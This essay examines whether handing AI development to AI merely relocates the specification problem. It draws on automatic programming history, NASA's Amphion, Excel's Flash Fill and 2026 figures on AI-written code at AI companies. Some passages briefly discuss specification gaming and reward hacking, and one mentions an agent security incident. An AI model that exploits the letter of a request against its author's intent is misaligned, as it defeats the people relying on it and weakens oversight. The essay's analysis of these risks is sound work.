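# Does delegating AI development to AI move the specification problem rather than solve it?

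## The claim, and how to test it

In automatic programming, a computer writes programs from a description of what they should do. Researchers have worked towards this since the 1940s. Over the past two years, AI systems based on large language models have made it ordinary practice, especially at the companies that build those systems. At these companies, AI now writes most of the code for the next generation of AI.

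An old objection to this kind of automation is that people still have to do the hardest part of the work, which is to say exactly what they want. A machine that builds faster does not help a person who cannot do that. If the objection is right, delegating AI development to AI only moves the difficulty, and people will face it again when they write the goals or check the results. People have automated pieces of this work for decades, in spreadsheets, operating systems, cloud services and mathematics, so we can partly test the objection by looking at what they still had to specify.

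### One request, two programs

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates the specification problem with a request that a beginner could program: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, keeping one copy of each number gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, while dropping every number that appears more than once gives `[1, 3, 4]`. A shop emailing its customers wants the first treatment for its address list, but an auditor who distrusts any repeated invoice number wants the second. A language model typically answers with one line of Python that keeps one copy of each number, so the auditor gets a program that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

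*Intent* is what a person wants from a piece of work, including what they have not said or not yet decided. A *specification* is any statement of what someone wants that a builder works from, such as a logical formula, a set of examples, a test suite, a written request, or a score to raise. The *implementation* is what the builder makes, here the line of Python. *Verification* means checking only that the implementation satisfies the specification. The auditor's faulty program satisfies the request as worded because of *underspecification*, which means that several different results satisfy the request but the auditor wants only one of them. The *specification problem* is the general difficulty of producing a specification that only the intended results satisfy.

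Writing the program faster doesn't help determine which list is right. A person might write either program in a minute and a model in a second, but both have the same seven words to go on. Only information about the user can settle the question. Lahiri observes that a human developer gets this information from conversation and knowledge of the field, while a language model relies on statistical patterns in its training data. This slightly overstates the difference, since a coding agent can also resolve the ambiguity by reading the surrounding files or asking a question, though its speed in writing code still doesn't help.

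Greater precision helps, up to a point. A *formal specification* is one in a language with exact meaning, so that a computer can check work against it. Lahiri gives one for the auditor's reading. With *a* for the input list and *r* for the output, it comes to two conditions:

- every number in *r* occurs exactly once in *a*;
- every number that occurs exactly once in *a* also occurs in *r*.

The list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` fails because 2 occurs twice in the input, and `[1, 3, 4]` passes, so the formula resolves the ambiguity in the English. It also accepts `[4, 3, 1]`, which may or may not matter to the auditor. Although the formula is meant to remove duplicates, it accepts `[1, 1, 3, 4]` too, because 1 occurs only once in *a* and neither condition limits how often it may occur in *r*. Adding the condition that no number occurs twice in *r* fixes this, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

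A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct result and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. For an auditor who does not care about order, Lahiri's two conditions are sound and incomplete. Nobody can establish either property by staring at the formula, because "correct" refers to the intent, and the only authority on that is the user. (Having AI draft such formulas and question the user about them is what Lahiri means by intent formalization.)

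Returning `[1, 1, 3, 4]` because the checker lets it pass would be *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a specification in a way its author did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking when the specification is a score or a reward. Scores are especially easy to game because most are *proxy measures*, numbers people use in place of the real goal because a computer can calculate them.

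### The claim before language models

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) asked whether automatic programming could supply the software for the US Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas, a software engineer, had just resigned from the programme's computing panel. Parnas traced the phrase "automatic programming" to a paper that Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. Gorn's system, which programmers would now call an assembler, let them write a short code such as CLA and punched the holes for them. The phrase later covered FORTRAN and ALGOL, whose notation is closer to algebra. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

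Parnas granted that better languages had cut the detail a programmer must handle and had made programs more reliable. But programmers were still giving the machine a program, and they could still make errors in it. If they instead described only the desired result, with no method, Parnas expected the resulting programs to be hopelessly slow. He added that people make mistakes in such descriptions just as they do in algorithms.

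Recent results weaken the worry about slowness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its best model in April 2026 achieved an average speedup of about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

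The worry about mistakes has held up better, and Parnas's deeper worry about missile defence was that nobody had the information to write a specification worth trusting. The software had to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the day of battle. In that situation, automatic programming was "no help at all". Mathematical proof was no help either, because it would show only that the program met its specification, which might itself be wrong or incomplete.

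From 1977, Parnas also worked on rebuilding a US Navy real-time program by the best academic methods. He reported that software engineers knew how to write complete and precise requirements documents, and that the hard part was making the decisions that go into them. Often nobody could make those decisions before having a working system to try out. This complicates the objection, because it suggests that the client works out some of the missing specification by trying things, and that nobody knows it beforehand. If so, a builder who delivers a trial version in an afternoon instead of a year helps with the specification indirectly, by giving the client something to react to.

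Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, defined the job more broadly. Besides an automatic compiler, automatic programming needed a way to acquire the specification, a way to determine that it was the intended one, and an interactive way to translate it down to a level the compiler could handle. Parnas treats a trustworthy specification as something one must have before automation can help, whereas Balzer treats getting one as part of what there is to automate. On Balzer's view, the objection describes unfinished work, and a system that writes flawless code from the wrong specification has done only part of the task.

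Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, went through the popular hope piece by piece. They called it the "cocktail party" description: an end user who knows only their own field writes a brief requirement, a system that knows only programming turns it into an efficient program, and programming as an occupation ends. They counted six myths in this:

1. The system needs no knowledge of the user's field.
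2. One system can serve end users, in any field, with no human assistance.
3. A requirement can be complete.
4. Work flows one way, from requirement to program.
5. There will be no more programming.
6. There will, at any rate, be no more large programming projects.

They countered the first by describing how a company gets a new accounting system. A manager who knows little accounting writes a short request. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement that other accountants can judge. A systems analyst, who needs to know a good deal about both accounting and programming, translates that into a specification for programmers, and a programmer writes the code. Nobody who knows only accounting ever talks to someone who knows only programming. The manager's request can be short only because it is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, and because people further down the chain know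 enough to repair it. Barstow had come to a similar view in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* after studying software that interprets measurements from oil wells. Knowledge of the field seemed to matter at least as much as skill in deduction or programming.

Their example against complete requirements is a cash machine. The basic steps of a withdrawal are easy to list. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, and picks an account and an amount, and the machine pays out. A complete requirement would also cover what is on each screen and receipt, where the bank keeps the passwords and how it guards them against fraud by its own staff, how quickly the machine must respond, and what it should do about a card that someone has tampered with. It would list every error that could arise in the customer's typing, the machine, the central computer and the lines between them, with the proper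 response to each. The bank also wants the program to be fast, readable, cheap and finished soon. Those wishes compete, so stating them fully in advance is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

People sometimes compare requirements to contracts. Rich and Waters accepted the comparison but did not conclude from it that the bank should write a longer document. They argued that contracts work only while both parties try in good faith to reach a common end, because a party that stops trying can always cheat within the wording. An automatic programming system must therefore make a good-faith effort to satisfy the spirit of what it receives, fill the gaps with reasonable assumptions, and explain those assumptions so that the user can correct them.

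This is the early literature's best answer to the objection, but it requires a system that both knows what a reasonable bank would want and aims at it. In 1992 that knowledge looked out of reach, since the system would have had to be an expert in every field, and Rich and Waters saw no hint of such a system. Large language models now supply much of the knowledge, but that doesn't guarantee the right aim. A system whose training rewarded a score may exploit the wording of a request much as a cheating contractor would. Even when the builder acts in good faith, every gap it fills is an assumption that somebody may need to check, so the client has less to write but more to review. A client who knows little of the field may not be able to judge those assumptions, a point the alignment researcher John Wentworth later pressed against handing safety research to AI.

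### What AI does in AI development in late 2026

*Automated AI research* means AI agents choosing, running or interpreting the experiments and engineering that improve AI systems. Automation has gone furthest in engineering, where Anthropic says humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. According to the company, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a proxy measure and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

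OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases proposed by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, agent use grew in every category of research activity, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, but it is hard to conclude much from that because a decision takes few words whoever makes it.

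Agents still need human help with longer tasks. More than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and that would take a human four to eight hours, involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions presumably supplied what the first request had left out and others corrected plain errors, but the figure doesn't separate the two. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

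Writing the code is also different from leading the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that by the company's own figure Claude leads about a quarter of the work. That is far below Claude's share of the code, although the two numbers measure different things.

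Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, said in January 2026 that the evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. In the one notable outside study since then, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI's help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate is also limited to tasks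 for which somebody has already dealt with the specification problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar accounts of what people still do. At OpenAI, people choose the direction of research, pick out the ideas and findings that deserve more work, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, hold back or release a system. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving its agents, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Anthropic says its people are still better than AI at picking problems worth solving, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and knowing when to abandon an approach. When Claude agents ran an open-ended safety project this spring, humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI, likewise said in *Is It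 Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

This boundary may shift. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64 percent of the time. The test is biased in the models' favor, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had room to do better, and the judge was another Claude that could see how the session ended. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a smaller task than choosing what to investigate. Still, the score is rising, and Anthropic thinks research taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

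The old objection looks strongest at present when applied to checking. Yang calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems, and Schlak describes Anthropic's developers going through AI-written code line by line. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint there. But the company is delegating some of the checking as well. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that about one in three of the bugs that caused earlier claude.ai incidents would not have got past it. Anthropic's headline success rate on the most open-ended tasks, 76 percent in May, also depends on a Claude model's judgment. Effort has plainly shifted from writing to checking, but counts of output can't show whether checking takes people as much effort as writing once did.

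### Moved, reduced or solved

Delegation *moves* the specification problem if the human work of stating what is wanted and checking whether the AI did it stays as large as before, or falls on someone else. It *reduces* the problem if that work shrinks, and *solves* it if that work no longer limits the result.

The auditor's list can illustrate all of these. If the auditor must write out three formal conditions to get one line of Python, the problem has moved, and delegating wasn't worth the effort. If the auditor skips the conditions and a colleague finds the missing invoices months later, the problem has moved to the colleague. If the builder shows `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and `[1, 3, 4]` side by side and asks which is right, the auditor only has to glance at them and choose. If the builder can tell from the surrounding files that this is an audit, and is right often enough that nobody needs to check,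 the problem is solved for this sort of task.

Real cases are messier, partly because people ask for more once building gets easier. Rich and Waters expected most of the gain from automation to go into programs that were "enormous rather than merely huge", so the total work of specification could grow even while each program needed less of it. A fair comparison holds the result fixed and counts everyone's work, not just that of the person making the request. Spreadsheets freed office workers from relying on programmers, but the workers took on the programming themselves, since, as Rich and Waters noted, maintaining a complicated spreadsheet is very much like maintaining a program.

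Four questions bring out these differences in any particular case:

1. What did the machine take over?
2. What did people still have to state?
3. Who paid for that, and how much?
4. How did a wrong statement come to light?

The third question calls for an amount because effort that one specialist makes once for thousands of users is very different from effort that every user must make every time. The fourth is included because a specification can be wrong for years without visible effects, and the harm the mistake does depends on when and how people discover it (through a failed test, a puzzled user or an accident).

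FORTRAN is a convenient test case. It automated the translation of formulas into machine instructions, but people still had to state the algorithm step by step. Scientists spent their own time writing programs where they would once have had to hire a programmer, which Rich and Waters thought arguably a greater step forward than anything since. People found wrong statements by running the program and disliking the answer. Parnas called programming "a trial and error craft", and testing and correction took at least as much time as the first draft. FORTRAN therefore reduced the specification problem and moved part of what remained from the programmer to the scientist.

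## NASA's Amphion: programs derived from logical specifications

Fortran freed scientists from writing machine instructions, but they still had to write out the method. In the late 1960s, a few researchers tried to automate the method as well, so that a person would state only what the result must satisfy. Their technique, *deductive synthesis*, produces a program by proving from a formal specification that a suitable output always exists, then extracting the program from the proof. About 25 years later, NASA used it in Amphion, a system that wrote Fortran programs for planetary scientists. Amphion's developers reported enough about the effort involved to allow a rough check on whether the system saved more work than it took.

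### How a proof can contain a program

A specification for deductive synthesis has the form "for every input *x* there is an output *y* such that P(*x*, *y*)", where P is the relation the user wants between input and output. In sorting, for instance, P requires *y* to contain the same numbers as *x*, in increasing order, but doesn't specify how to sort them.

Deductive synthesis needs a *constructive* proof of such a sentence. Manna and Waldinger explain in *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (1992) that the proof has to supply a way of computing the output, and that this method becomes the basis of the program. A proof by contradiction may not be enough, because it can show that a suitable *y* must exist without showing how to find it.

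Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, tried this with QA3, a program that answered questions by proving theorems. QA3 carried a placeholder for the answer through each proof, and the steps of the proof filled it in. The result was a single output if the question was about one particular input, and a program if it was about all inputs. The user could also use the same relation P to check a single output or verify a program that somebody else had written.

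QA3 wrote a program that puts two numbers in order (return the pair if the first is smaller, otherwise swap them). Sorting a whole list was much harder. Green had to split the job in two by specifying a helper function that merges one number into a sorted list. Green also had to name the sorting function, fix its number of arguments and supply the induction hypothesis, which is the assumption that the function already works on the rest of the list. Even then QA3 took too long, and it succeeded only after Green rewrote the axioms. Anyone who can supply all that can nearly write the sorting program themselves.

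Green's formula also has a problem much like the one in the auditor's request. It requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, regardless of how often each occurs, and each number to be less than the next. For the list 2, 1, 2, the only output that qualifies is 1, 2, which drops one of the 2s. Green avoided this problem by assuming that no number occurs twice, but he stated that assumption only in the English explanation, not in the formula.

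In *PROW*, presented at the same conference, Waldinger and Lee (1969) described a system that turned logical specifications into LISP programs. They wrote that its programs were free from logical errors and needed no debugging. But a program that satisfied Green's formula for every list would still lose the second 2, and debugging the code would not reveal the fault, because the code would correctly implement the formula.

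Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, argued that the 1969 systems had trouble with loops because of mathematical induction. A proof about lists of every length needs induction, which fitted badly into the proof method those systems used. Manna and Waldinger made induction one of the basic rules of their own method. They laid out a derivation as a table with columns for the assumptions, the goals to prove, and the piece of program that went with each. When a goal matched the original goal but with a smaller input, they could assume that the program already worked for that input and enter a call to the program itself in the last column. In their example of whole-number division, the quotient of *i* by *j* is 0 if *i* is less than *j*, and otherwise it is one more than the quotient of *i* − *j* by *j*. The same proof gives a program for the remainder if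 the user asks for that instead. The method had not yet been implemented.

### The square root, step by step

One of Manna and Waldinger's sample specifications is for the whole-number square root. Given a whole number *n* ≥ 0, the program must find a whole number *z* such that *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)². For *n* = 10 the answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

In *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm*, Kreitz derived several programs from this specification with Nuprl, a system that can extract a program from a proof. The simplest proof is by induction on *n*.

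For the base case, *n* = 0, choose *z* = 0. The conditions become 0 ≤ 0 and 0 < 1, which are both true.

For the induction step, suppose that *n* − 1 already has a root *r*, so that *r*² ≤ *n* − 1 and *n* − 1 < (*r* + 1)². There are two cases:

- If (*r* + 1)² ≤ *n*, choose *r* + 1. The first condition holds by assumption. For the second, *n* − 1 < (*r* + 1)² means that *n* is at most (*r* + 1)², which is less than (*r* + 2)².
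- If (*r* + 1)² > *n*, choose *r*. The second condition now holds by assumption, and the first holds because *r*² was already no greater than *n* − 1.

The program that comes out of this proof is short:

```
sqrt(n):
  if n = 0, return 0
  let r = sqrt(n − 1)
  if (r + 1)² ≤ n, return r + 1
  otherwise return r
```

Each line comes from an identifiable part of the proof:

| Part of the proof | Part of the program |
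|---|---|
| The base case, with 0 as the chosen value | The first test, which returns 0 |
| The assumption that *n* − 1 has a root *r* | The recursive call, sqrt(*n* − 1) |
| The split into two cases | The test on (*r* + 1)² |
| The values chosen in the two cases | The two results, *r* + 1 and *r* |
| The arithmetic showing that these values qualify | Nothing, since the program doesn't need it to run |

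This program is impractical for large numbers, since it calls itself a million times for *n* = 1,000,000. Kreitz then proved the same theorem with a different induction, which assumes a root *r* for *n*/4 (rounded down) instead of *n* − 1. The root of *n* must then be 2*r* or 2*r* + 1, and the resulting program needs only ten recursive calls for *n* = 1,000,000.

The specification is identical in both cases. The formula left out speed, which was part of the intent, and Kreitz achieved it by choosing the induction. Rich and Waters had complained that nothing in theorem proving favours the proof that corresponds to an efficient program. Parnas was too pessimistic in expecting programs made from pure descriptions to be hopelessly slow, but a person or a program has to choose the proof well. Kreitz adds that known proof strategies can find all of these proofs automatically.

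### What the planetary scientists drew

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) maintains SPICELIB, a library of Fortran subroutines for calculating where planets and spacecraft are and what an instrument can see from a given position. The library was good, but Lowry, Philpot and colleagues explained in *AMPHION* that users of such libraries seldom had the time or inclination to learn them. Many thought writing their own code would take less effort.

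Suppose a scientist on the Galileo mission wanted to know the angle at which sunlight struck Jupiter at the point nearest the spacecraft. Light takes time to travel, so a program to calculate this had to use Jupiter's position when the light reaching Galileo left it, and the Sun's position when that light left the Sun. It also had to convert between several time formats and coordinate frames, because the subroutines used different ones.

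With Amphion, the scientist drew a diagram instead. The scientist used menus to add Galileo, Jupiter, the Sun, a photon travelling from the Sun to Jupiter and another travelling from Jupiter to Galileo. The scientist then added the point on Jupiter nearest the spacecraft and two rays from that point, one perpendicular to the surface and one towards the Sun. The input was the time, in the format of Galileo's clock, and the output was the angle between the two rays, in radians. The diagram included no other units and no coordinate frames.

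Amphion translated this into a theorem of the usual form: for every time on Galileo's clock there is an angle that fits the diagram. An automatic prover called SNARK then looked for a constructive proof in which the answer used only operations that SPICELIB could carry out. It drew on a *domain theory*, a set of axioms about solar-system geometry and about what each subroutine does. One axiom related a photon's arrival time to its departure time, so SNARK could work back from Galileo's clock to the right moment at Jupiter, and from there to the right moment at the Sun. The axioms also included the conditions for using each subroutine. For example, the subroutine that finds where a line of sight meets a planet's surface works only if all its inputs are in the same coordinate frame, so SNARK had to insert the conversions before using it.

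The resulting program makes nearly twenty subroutine calls and subtracts the light's travel time twice. In a second paper, also called *AMPHION*, Lowry, Philpot and colleagues reported that Amphion generated the program in 52 seconds of computing time on a workstation of the period. By then the system had written over a hundred programs, and only four had taken more than three minutes.

The savings in human time were larger. According to Lowry and colleagues, experienced users needed about five minutes to specify a program that would take SPICELIB's own developers an hour to code. After a one-hour tutorial, new users could draw a specification in fifteen minutes for a program that would take a newcomer to the library a couple of days to get working. These are estimates by Amphion's developers, and Lowry and colleagues called the tenfold gain a qualitative assessment. The exact ratios deserve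 little weight, but a gap between fifteen minutes and two days is hard to attribute to estimation error alone.

Programs were also quick to change. For a version of the sunlight problem that used the centre of an instrument's view, the user altered an earlier diagram in a few minutes, and Amphion wrote a substantially different program in 96 seconds. Amphion wrote each program from scratch, so nobody could introduce a bug by patching old code.

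Amphion did so much better than QA3 partly because its task was easier. The subroutines already contained the loops, so SNARK mostly had to choose and connect subroutines, and it could avoid the inductions that QA3 had failed at.

### A correct program for the wrong point

Amphion caught many mistakes before it wrote any code. Its menus ruled out combinations that made no sense in the domain theory. A checker then tried to solve a simplified version of the problem that ignored input and output formats. It reported conflicting constraints, and it reported an object as under-constrained if it could not work that object out from the inputs. For instance, if a scientist forgot the photon between the Sun and Jupiter, nothing would fix the time at the Sun, and the checker should have flagged that time.

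Amphion would still accept a complete and consistent diagram of the wrong problem. The point on Jupiter nearest Galileo is at the centre of an instrument's view only when the instrument points straight down. A scientist who wanted to interpret a photograph but drew the diagram for the nearest point would get a provably correct program for the wrong place on Jupiter. This is the auditor's problem again, and the prover cannot catch this mistake because a scientist might reasonably want either point.

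NASA later gave users a better chance of noticing when a diagram described the wrong problem. *Automated Software Engineering Research at NASA Ames*, the abstract of a talk, describes an animation component that simulated what a generated program computed, and another component that explained the program. A scientist watching the animation might well notice that the line of sight goes to the wrong place. It is hard to tell how much this mattered in practice, because Lowry and colleagues timed their users but did not report how often finished diagrams had this kind of error.

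The guarantee of correctness also depended on the domain theory. Lowry and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since people could verify the theory once and then trust every program derived from it. Amphion's users never had to prove anything about code they had already written, which takes much of the labour in formally verified software such as the seL4 kernel. But a single wrong axiom that this check missed could put the same error into every program that relied on it.

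### What the axioms cost

The scientists could be brief because other people had already formalized their field. An expert on SPICELIB and experts in formal methods began with nine typical problems. Over a couple of weeks, they revised their vocabulary several times until they could state all nine briefly and naturally. Lowry and colleagues described this as creative work that went well beyond writing down shared concepts. The first version of the full domain theory took three months.

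Correct axioms were not enough to make the system usable. A general-purpose prover tries so many combinations that its search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Conversions were especially troublesome, because if one axiom converts calendar time to astronomers' time scale and another converts it back, the prover can alternate between them forever. Specialists therefore rewrote axioms and added rules of thumb to steer the search.

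That steering was fragile. Roach and Van Baalen reported in *Experience Report on Automated Procedure Construction for Deductive Synthesis* (2002) that new or changed axioms often interacted unpredictably with old ones, so the specialists had to tune the system again. They called this "the major impediment" to building and maintaining Amphion applications. By then the theory for SPICELIB had 330 axioms, and space scientists were using Amphion's programs to help plan the Cassini mission to Saturn.

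Roach and Van Baalen then automated much of the tuning. Their tool, TOPS, looked for groups of axioms that matched a library of known patterns and replaced them with fast special-purpose procedures. They compared it with the experts' hand-tuned version on 27 specifications, about half of which came from problems supplied by experts in the field. As the problems got larger, the number of steps TOPS needed grew about a third as fast as the number the hand-tuned version needed. The method works only where the prover can look up the pieces it needs in simple tables, as it could for solar-system geometry. TOPS also did not check whether the axioms were true.

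Lowry and colleagues gave no head-count for the first three months of work on the domain theory. If two people worked full time at 160 hours a month, they spent 960 hours. An expert who specifies a program in five minutes instead of coding it for an hour saves 55 minutes, so it would take roughly 1,050 programs to recover that time. A newcomer who spends fifteen minutes instead of two eight-hour days saves 15 hours and 45 minutes, so about 60 programs would be enough.

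The hundred-odd programs that Amphion had written by then fall between these figures. If there were exactly a hundred, about 59 of them would have to replace a newcomer's two days of work for the project to break even. That seems optimistic for a system still in testing, when some of the programs were presumably trials that nobody would otherwise have written. The assumption of two people is also generous, because the paper mentions "experts" in formal methods in the plural. With three people, the break-even point rises to about 1,570 programs if experts would otherwise have written them, or 91 if newcomers would. The estimate leaves out the work of building the prover and the interface, and all the later tuning. However, each additional scientist who used the same axioms spread the work of writing them over more programs.

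So Amphion reduced the specification problem for the scientists and moved part of it to the people who wrote the axioms. Whether this was worthwhile overall depends mostly on how many newcomers used Amphion.

### Is the specification as hard as the program?

The usual assessment of deductive synthesis is harsher. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh wrote in *Program Synthesis* (2017) that the approach assumed a complete formal specification, which in many cases "proved to be as complicated as writing the program itself".

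The evidence for this is good when people start from bare logic. Rich and Waters considered the small task of reading a string such as " 42 " as an octal number (base eight) and returning its value, or −1 if the string is not a valid number. A Pascal program for this takes 17 lines. Their logical specification needs one formula for which strings are valid and another for the value of each, and both formulas use many quantifiers. Rich and Waters admitted that it was "far from obvious" that the second formula gave the right value. Someone who had to write that specification would probably do better to write the Pascal program instead.

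They also wrote the task in a restricted form of English with many terms the system already understood, such as "recognizer" and "octal number". That version took about five short lines. They thought most users would put up with an awkward language if it already defined nearly everything they wanted to say. Amphion's diagrams worked on the same principle. Similarly, the square root specification is so short because arithmetic already supplies multiplication and "less than".

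The verdict was therefore wrong for the scientists using Amphion, who spent five minutes writing a specification instead of an hour writing code. It was an understatement for the people who wrote the axioms, who by the same assumptions worked 960 hours before anyone saved an hour. A specification can be much easier to write than a program if somebody has already defined the right terms, and the important question is whether enough people will use those terms to justify the effort.

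Solar-system geometry suited Amphion because scientists already agreed on what a ray or an angle is, JPL had already written and tested the subroutines, and many people wanted variations on the same few questions. There is no similarly settled vocabulary for the fraud, tampering and confusing screens in Rich and Waters's cash machine example. Amphion's developers planned to extend it to space shuttle flight planning and airflow simulation, but each new field needed its own domain theory. Roach and Van Baalen wrote in 2002 that deductive synthesis had not spread widely because usable systems were difficult to build.

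Gulwani and colleagues give another reason. Like Parnas, they noticed that users often don't know at the start everything they want, and a better vocabulary would not solve that problem. Many researchers responded by turning to *inductive programming*, which infers a program from a few examples of inputs and outputs that the user provides.

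## Excel's Flash Fill: programs inferred from examples

Microsoft added Flash Fill to Excel in 2013, and it became the first mass-market inductive programming tool. To extract the surnames from a column of full names, a user types one surname in the next column. Flash Fill infers a small program from that example and runs it on the remaining rows.

The idea came from online forums where Excel users ask experts for help. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) found that users mostly specified what they wanted with a few example inputs and outputs. Their exchanges with experts could take days. In one, a user wanted to pull phone numbers out of long, messy strings. The expert wrote a program that took the twelve characters after the first "]". It failed on a row without a bracket, so the user posted that row, and the expert wrote a program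 that looked for the first hyphen instead. That failed on a row with a hyphen in a name. The expert then searched for the pattern of a phone number, with groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and this worked on the whole sheet.

Both failed programs fit every example the expert had at the time, so a competent human ran into underspecification just as a machine would. Gulwani concluded that nobody should expect users to pick representative examples on the first try. But the exchange also shows that a spreadsheet user can succeed with much less than a complete specification. For example, the expert could have required digits in the phone number or allowed any character, and nobody had to choose because both versions gave the same results on the user's rows.

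### How Flash Fill keeps track of millions of programs

Flash Fill considers only programs in a small language for handling text. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes the language in detail. A program builds its output by joining pieces, each of which is either fixed text or text copied from between two positions in the input. A position can be a count of characters ("after the third character") or a pattern ("just before the second number"). A loop can repeat a piece, for example to turn "International Business Machines" into "IBM". Conditions let a program treat rows differently, for example by adding the area code 425 only to phone numbers that lack one. Gulwani left out some common features, such as alternatives inside a pattern, because they would have made the search for programs too slow.

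Even in this small language, a huge number of programs fit a single example. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wanted to put "Mr." before each name in a column and typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text or a copy of a letter in "Roger". Flash Fill finds more than a thousand ways to copy that one letter and more than ten thousand ways to copy "Roger", so over ten million programs fit the example.

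It would be far too slow to list these one at a time, so Flash Fill stores them in a graph:

1. It places a node at each end of the output text and between every two neighbouring characters.
2. It draws an edge from each node to every later node. Each edge stands for the stretch of text between its two nodes.
3. It labels each edge with all the expressions that would produce that stretch from the input.
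4. Any path from the first node to the last, with one label chosen for each edge, is a program that fits the example.

The graph for an output of *n* characters needs only *n*(*n* + 1)/2 edges but has 2^(*n*−1) paths. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so its graph has 45 edges and 256 paths, and each path stands for many programs. The edge labels also save space. If there are a hundred ways to describe where a copied piece starts and a hundred to describe where it ends, Flash Fill stores the 200 descriptions instead of the 10,000 combinations.

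When the user gives a second example, Flash Fill builds a second graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both. If no program appears in both, it handles the two examples in separate branches of a conditional. Gulwani's prototype took less than a tenth of a second per round on average. Flash Fill finds programs easily and the difficulty is choosing among them, whereas in Amphion the hard part was finding a program, and specialists had to steer the prover.

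### One bracket too many

Ellis and Gulwani (2017), in *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, give an example in which this choice goes wrong. A user has a column of codes such as "[CPT-00350" and wants to add the missing closing bracket. The user types "[CPT-00350]" beside the first code. Further down, there is a code that already has its bracket. At least two programs fit the example:

| Input | Copy everything, then add "]" | Copy up to the last digit, then add "]" |
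|---|---|---|
| [CPT-00350 | [CPT-00350] | [CPT-00350] |
| [CPT-115] | [CPT-115]] | [CPT-115] |

PROSE, the Microsoft software library that grew out of Flash Fill and similar tools, picked the program that copies everything because it is simpler. Most people would see at once that "[CPT-115]]" is wrong, since they know that brackets come in pairs and that entries in a column usually look alike, but the example includes neither fact. The user could supply the missing information by correcting the bad row, but would first have to notice the error, which might be in row 4,000. John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, warned that Flash Fill's results would mostly be fine but that "there might be exceptions that you don't notice".

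### Where the missing information came from

Flash Fill originally ranked the smallest and simplest programs highest. Microsoft refused to ship it until it could learn common tasks from one example, and simplicity alone was not good enough for that. When a user turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." should be treated as fixed text, even though that letter also appears in the input. But when a user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the "M" should come from the input, so that "Louis Johnson" becomes "L.Johnson".

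Singh and Gulwani therefore had a computer learn the ranking from past tasks. Each training task had several examples. They counted a program as correct if it fitted all of them, and as incorrect if it fitted one but failed on another. The computer then adjusted the weights of clues so that at least one correct program scored higher than every incorrect one as often as possible. The clues included how long a copied piece was, whether the text around it was fixed, and how often people used a given pattern.

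They tested this on 175 tasks from help forums and Excel's product team, with five examples for each. The learned ranking cut the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In one run, they trained it on 30 percent of the tasks and tested it on the other 123:

| | Simplest program first | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
| Learned from at most two examples | 18 | 110 |
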